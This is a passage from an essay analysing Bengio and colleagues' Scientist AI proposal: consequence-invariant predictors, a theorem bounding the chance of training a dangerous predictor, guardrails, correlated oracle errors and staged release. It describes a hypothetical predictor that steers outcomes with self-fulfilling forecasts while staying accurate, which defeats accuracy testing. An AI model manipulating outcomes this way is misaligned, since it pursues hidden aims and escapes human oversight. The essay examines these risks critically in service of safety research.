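Bengio and colleagues give a toy example of what this is meant to prevent. A number moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast of an upward move is between 25% and 75%, that forecast becomes the true chance. A predictor could push the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. All its forecasts would be accurate, so no one could distinguish it from an honest predictor by testing its accuracy.

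In this example, however, nothing in the evidence distinguishes up from down. A fully consequence-invariant predictor must therefore treat them as mirror images. Let b(z) be how far its forecast of an upward move is above 50% when the number is z. The condition is

b(−z) = −b(z)

Under the symmetry condition, any pull towards 10 on one side of zero comes with an equal pull towards −10 on the other, so the predictor cannot drive the number to 10 from every starting point. The condition still allows a pull towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also require only the training process to be symmetric, and half-trained predictors will make lopsided errors by accident.

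Real training always stops short of the posterior, so they ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. The designers first name a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail then uses the predictor's own estimates to check each answer against that harm, and withholds the risky ones. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers.

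The next step is to sort all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. Two numbers then matter:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts.
- C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share within a band.

The theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

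If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most the product of these two bounds, C_bad × R_shell, so the average across bands cannot exceed it either. Showing that this product is small is harder than proving the bound.

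Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. Take a predictor that checks a mental health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be

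0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They expect C_bad to be small because the training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could favor them only if a feature it rewards happened to correlate with danger.

The tiny number in the example comes almost entirely from treating the errors as independent. Bengio and colleagues do this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume it. If one false belief, such as that a certain kind of remark is harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, a predictor would make all of them or none, and the dangerous share could be close to 1%. With a C_bad of 100, the bound would then be 100%, which rules out nothing. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that dangerous errors do not share a simple cause.

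Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Researchers could try to refute a claim that R_shell is small by producing many predictors and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the claim is true. If 1,000 random predictors from a band included no dangerous ones, the true share of dangerous predictors in that band could still be about 0.3%, and a C_bad of 100 would raise the bound to 30%.

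The theorem also requires that the starting assumptions and the data not favor a harmful result, and that the posterior be safe enough when used with the guardrail. The process for labeling the evidence is so far a list of requirements, not a working program.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words. As a partial remedy, they would have the system propose explicit statements, assign each a probability, and calculate its answer from them. This is stricter than reading a chatbot's reasoning, because the statements contribute to the answer. But the design also allows the network to answer quickly and directly, without that safeguard.

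### The failures that the argument excludes

The theorem covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden aims, not misuse or unintended errors. Most of the deployed systems' failures were unintended errors or were caused by the people around the software. Other parts of the design might still help with some of these failures.

| Deployed case | What went wrong | Could the design help? |
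|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | Too few examples | Yes, if the evidence included drug warnings |
| Chatbots and voting deadlines | Old or misread information | Only if someone kept the evidence up to date and the system read it correctly |
| Health-cost software | An accurate answer to the wrong question | Only if someone asked about illness |
| Invented court cases | Made-up text that looked real | Probably, because it could estimate the chance that a case exists |
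| Patriot shootings | A wrong classification and a crew trained to trust it | Partly, if a probability made the crew more cautious |
| nH Predict, if the plaintiffs are right | Managers used a projection to limit care | No, if they did so knowing that it would harm patients |

Scientist AI would have a real advantage over chatbots in citing court cases. A chatbot learns to continue text, so it can produce a convincing citation to a case that does not exist. Scientist AI would treat a citation as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether the case is real. Its training would also not reward it for pleasing the user.

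The pneumonia example shows how an honest answer can still be wrong. A doctor could ask the predictor for an asthma patient's risk at home, since Bengio and colleagues require it to handle questions about interventions. But the three invented hospitals with identical records could have true risks of 10%, 30% and 50%. If the predictor found the three explanations equally likely, its honest answer at every hospital would be 30%, which is much too high for one and much too low for another. More computing power would only bring its answer closer to 30%, so the evidence limits the promised improvement in accuracy.

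Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough training, overconfident answers will become rare among the questions people ask. This is reassuring for everyday questions, but a question that a government asks once, in a new kind of emergency, might be one of the exceptions, and it could matter more than all the others.

### One honest error and millions of users

Exclusions like these matter more because honest mistakes are not always small and scattered. A widely used oracle could repeat one honest mistake to all its users.

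Suppose 10 million people want to know whether they can safely take two common drugs together, and the correct answer is no. In one world they ask 10,000 doctors, each of whom advises 1,000 patients. In another they all ask the same oracle. Each doctor has a 5% chance of wrongly believing that the combination is safe, and so does the oracle.

| | 10,000 independent doctors | One oracle |
|---|---|---|
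| Average number of people given wrong advice | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance that nobody gets wrong advice | Practically zero | 95% |
| Chance that everybody gets wrong advice | Practically zero | 5% |

Both worlds have the same average error rate, but only the oracle can mislead everyone at once. That is worse if harm grows faster than the number of people affected, as when hospitals run out of beds. The oracle's error is also harder to discover. About 9,500 of the doctors warn their patients, who then do better than the patients of the other 500, and someone may notice. With one oracle, everyone gets the same advice, so there is no other group to compare them with.

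Real doctors read the same journals, so their errors are partly shared too. A more accurate oracle might also be worth the risk. If its chance of error were 1%, the average number of people misled would fall to 100,000, although there would still be a 1% chance of misleading all 10 million.

Falling costs make this kind of repetition more likely because they let developers run more copies of an AI, all with the same errors. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the growth in effective computing power continued for another decade, then for every copy developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people on Earth.

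A second opinion helps only if it can be wrong in a different way from the first. Another copy of the same AI would not help, and a second Scientist AI might not either, because its training has a single best solution. If two predictors had the same evidence and starting assumptions, their answers would become more similar as they improved, even where the evidence is misleading.

The Metaculus results also give a reason not to treat advisers as independent. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the −0.26 of the best ten. Weaker bots explain part of this gap, but averaging so many forecasts should have canceled most random errors. *AI Safety* recommends surrounding Scientist AI with different kinds of checks that are at least partly independent. For the two drugs, hospital reports of injuries would be a better check than another AI that had read the same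 studies.

The guardrail could help if the oracle assigned some probability to being wrong, but a guardrail that checks one answer at a time can miss the total risk, because a single extra answer hardly changes it. Suppose the oracle assigns a 5% probability to the combination being dangerous, in which case one user in 1,000 would suffer serious harm. Each user's extra risk is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, which a guardrail might reasonably allow. For the whole group, there is a 5% chance of about 10,000 injuries.

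Bengio and colleagues recognise that answers that are acceptable individually could have an unacceptable effect together. They therefore require the risk of the whole deployment to stay within the limit, and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers. The designers would have to define the harm as a large number of injuries and count all the answers together. The oracle could then withhold the advice or tell everyone to ask a pharmacist.

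If the oracle were confidently wrong, the guardrail would use the same mistaken estimate and release the answer. The theorem would not help either, because it measures danger by the posterior's probabilities. If the evidence wrongly implied that the drugs were safe together, a predictor that recommended them to 10 million people would not count as dangerous.

A staged release could catch even an error the system made with high confidence. The operators might give the new answer to 100,000 randomly chosen users while everyone else was still told to avoid the combination. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of these users would be seriously harmed anyway, and taking the drugs together harms another 1 in 1,000. About 200 people in the first group would then be harmed instead of 100, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The new answer would harm about 100 people in the test, compared with 10,000 if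 all 10 million users had followed it.

If the operators tried one predictor after another and kept whichever led to the fewest reported injuries, they would be selecting by consequences. This could favor a predictor that discourages people from reporting injuries. Consequence-invariant training would instead allow them to add the injuries to the evidence and train a new predictor on all of it.

Staging works best when harm appears quickly and affects the individuals who receive the advice. It would help much less with a slow harm such as cancer, which might appear only after the operators had released the answer to everyone. It doesn't help when a government asks for advice on a single decision, such as whether to start a war, because there is no small group to try the answer on first.
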